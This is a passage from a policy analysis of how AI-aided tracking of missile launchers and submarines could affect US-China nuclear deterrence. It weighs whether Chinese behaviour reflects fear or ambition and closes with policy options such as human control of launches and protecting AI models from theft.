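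### AI and the search for hidden missiles

AI bears directly on the nuclear dispute in one area, the tracking of missile trucks and submarines, because it can quickly search the large amounts of data that satellites and undersea sensors collect. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear the United States could use AI to find China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces and to give its missile defenses more accurate warning. With better tracking, a smaller share of China's missiles would survive a first strike, and even a small missile defense would have fewer warheads to stop.

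China has particular reason to worry. CSIS notes that China keeps one missile submarine on patrol at a time and that American forces would probably confine its submarines to waters where even its JL-3 missiles would be out of range of most of the United States. Its bombers add little. If China does not launch on warning, its ability to retaliate depends mainly on keeping its mobile missiles hidden.

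A disarming attack would still be extremely difficult. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that the attacker would have to simultaneously prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines and destroy the mobile launchers. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that interceptors would have to stop whatever survived. If each task had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the attacker would complete all four only 66 percent of the time. Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheap enough for the United States to put about 100,000 in orbit, but this is speculative, and such a system would be far larger than any now planned.

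James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection with Kreps and Brundage, doubts that even AGI could make such an attack reliable. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders who think a rival is close to being able to disarm them may attack first, even if the danger is imaginary. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, also list AI-aided tracking among the threats to deterrence.

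Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear stability can survive AI, because states can harden, hide and duplicate their weapons. But as with the silos, their confidence may be a poor guide to what the leadership will do.

If Chinese leaders become afraid, they might respond with more silos, more warheads and faster launch procedures, which Americans could take for ambition. They might also use AI to detect an attack sooner. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry that AI could make errors nobody can explain and that enemies could corrupt its training data. Either problem could set off a false alarm.

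China may also be developing similar methods to use against the United States. Yuan quotes a recent study that found Beijing has placed sensors in the oceans and in space "with the goal of eventually tracking US submarines around the globe". Such tracking could help China prepare a first strike, but China also needs to find American attack submarines, which could sink an invasion fleet near Taiwan.

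### Signs that would favor each reading

The table applies the reasoning from the nuclear case to AI. Its entries are inferences about what each motive would make more likely, and none would be decisive.

| What to watch | More likely if fear dominates | More likely if ambition dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI projects | Hiding missiles, detecting attacks and protecting command networks | Tracking US missile submarines and preparing operations against Taiwan |
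| A national superintelligence project | Begins after a comparable American project | Begins without one |
| American restraint that lasts for years | China slows its military programs | China uses the time to catch up and keeps going |
| International rules | China accepts inspections that also limit its own programs | China supports only rules that slow the United States |

Inspections would be the most informative of these because China would give up the most by accepting them. China has proposed agreements against using AI-enabled weapons on other countries' strategic forces. A frightened state would badly want such agreements, but a state that is behind also gives up little by proposing them. Refusals are hard to interpret too, since both China and the United States declined to join a declaration on military AI in February 2026.

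If Beijing mainly wants status from AI, it should care about rankings, public demonstrations and a leading role in world AI bodies, even where these do little for its security. Hatz cites Joslyn Barnhart's work on prestige in the space race, in which the superpowers competed to be first to reach highly visible milestones.

### Policies that make sense under both readings

Washington can act without first settling whether fear or ambition motivates China. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches protects the United States from an accident either way, and China has the same interest. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. It recommends a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers. Washington and Beijing could negotiate one in the intergovernmental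 dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University.

American companies could also protect their most capable models better against theft. This would deny China a shortcut if it is acting out of ambition, and it would not threaten China if it is acting out of fear.

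Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, think ordinary arms control will fail for AI because inspectors would need access to too many military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognizable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. If China adopted them, other governments would have less reason to fear its civilian AI. If it refused or cheated, those governments would learn something about its aims. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, because the data centers needed to build it would be large and distinct from most civilian ones. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such systems at smaller or scattered sites.

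Washington could also stop describing its goal as dominance, which would not require giving up any chips or weapons. Broad export controls are a harder choice because the case for them depends on China's motive, which outsiders have not been able to establish. The controls slow China if it is ambitious, but if it is frightened, they may convince it that it has to race.
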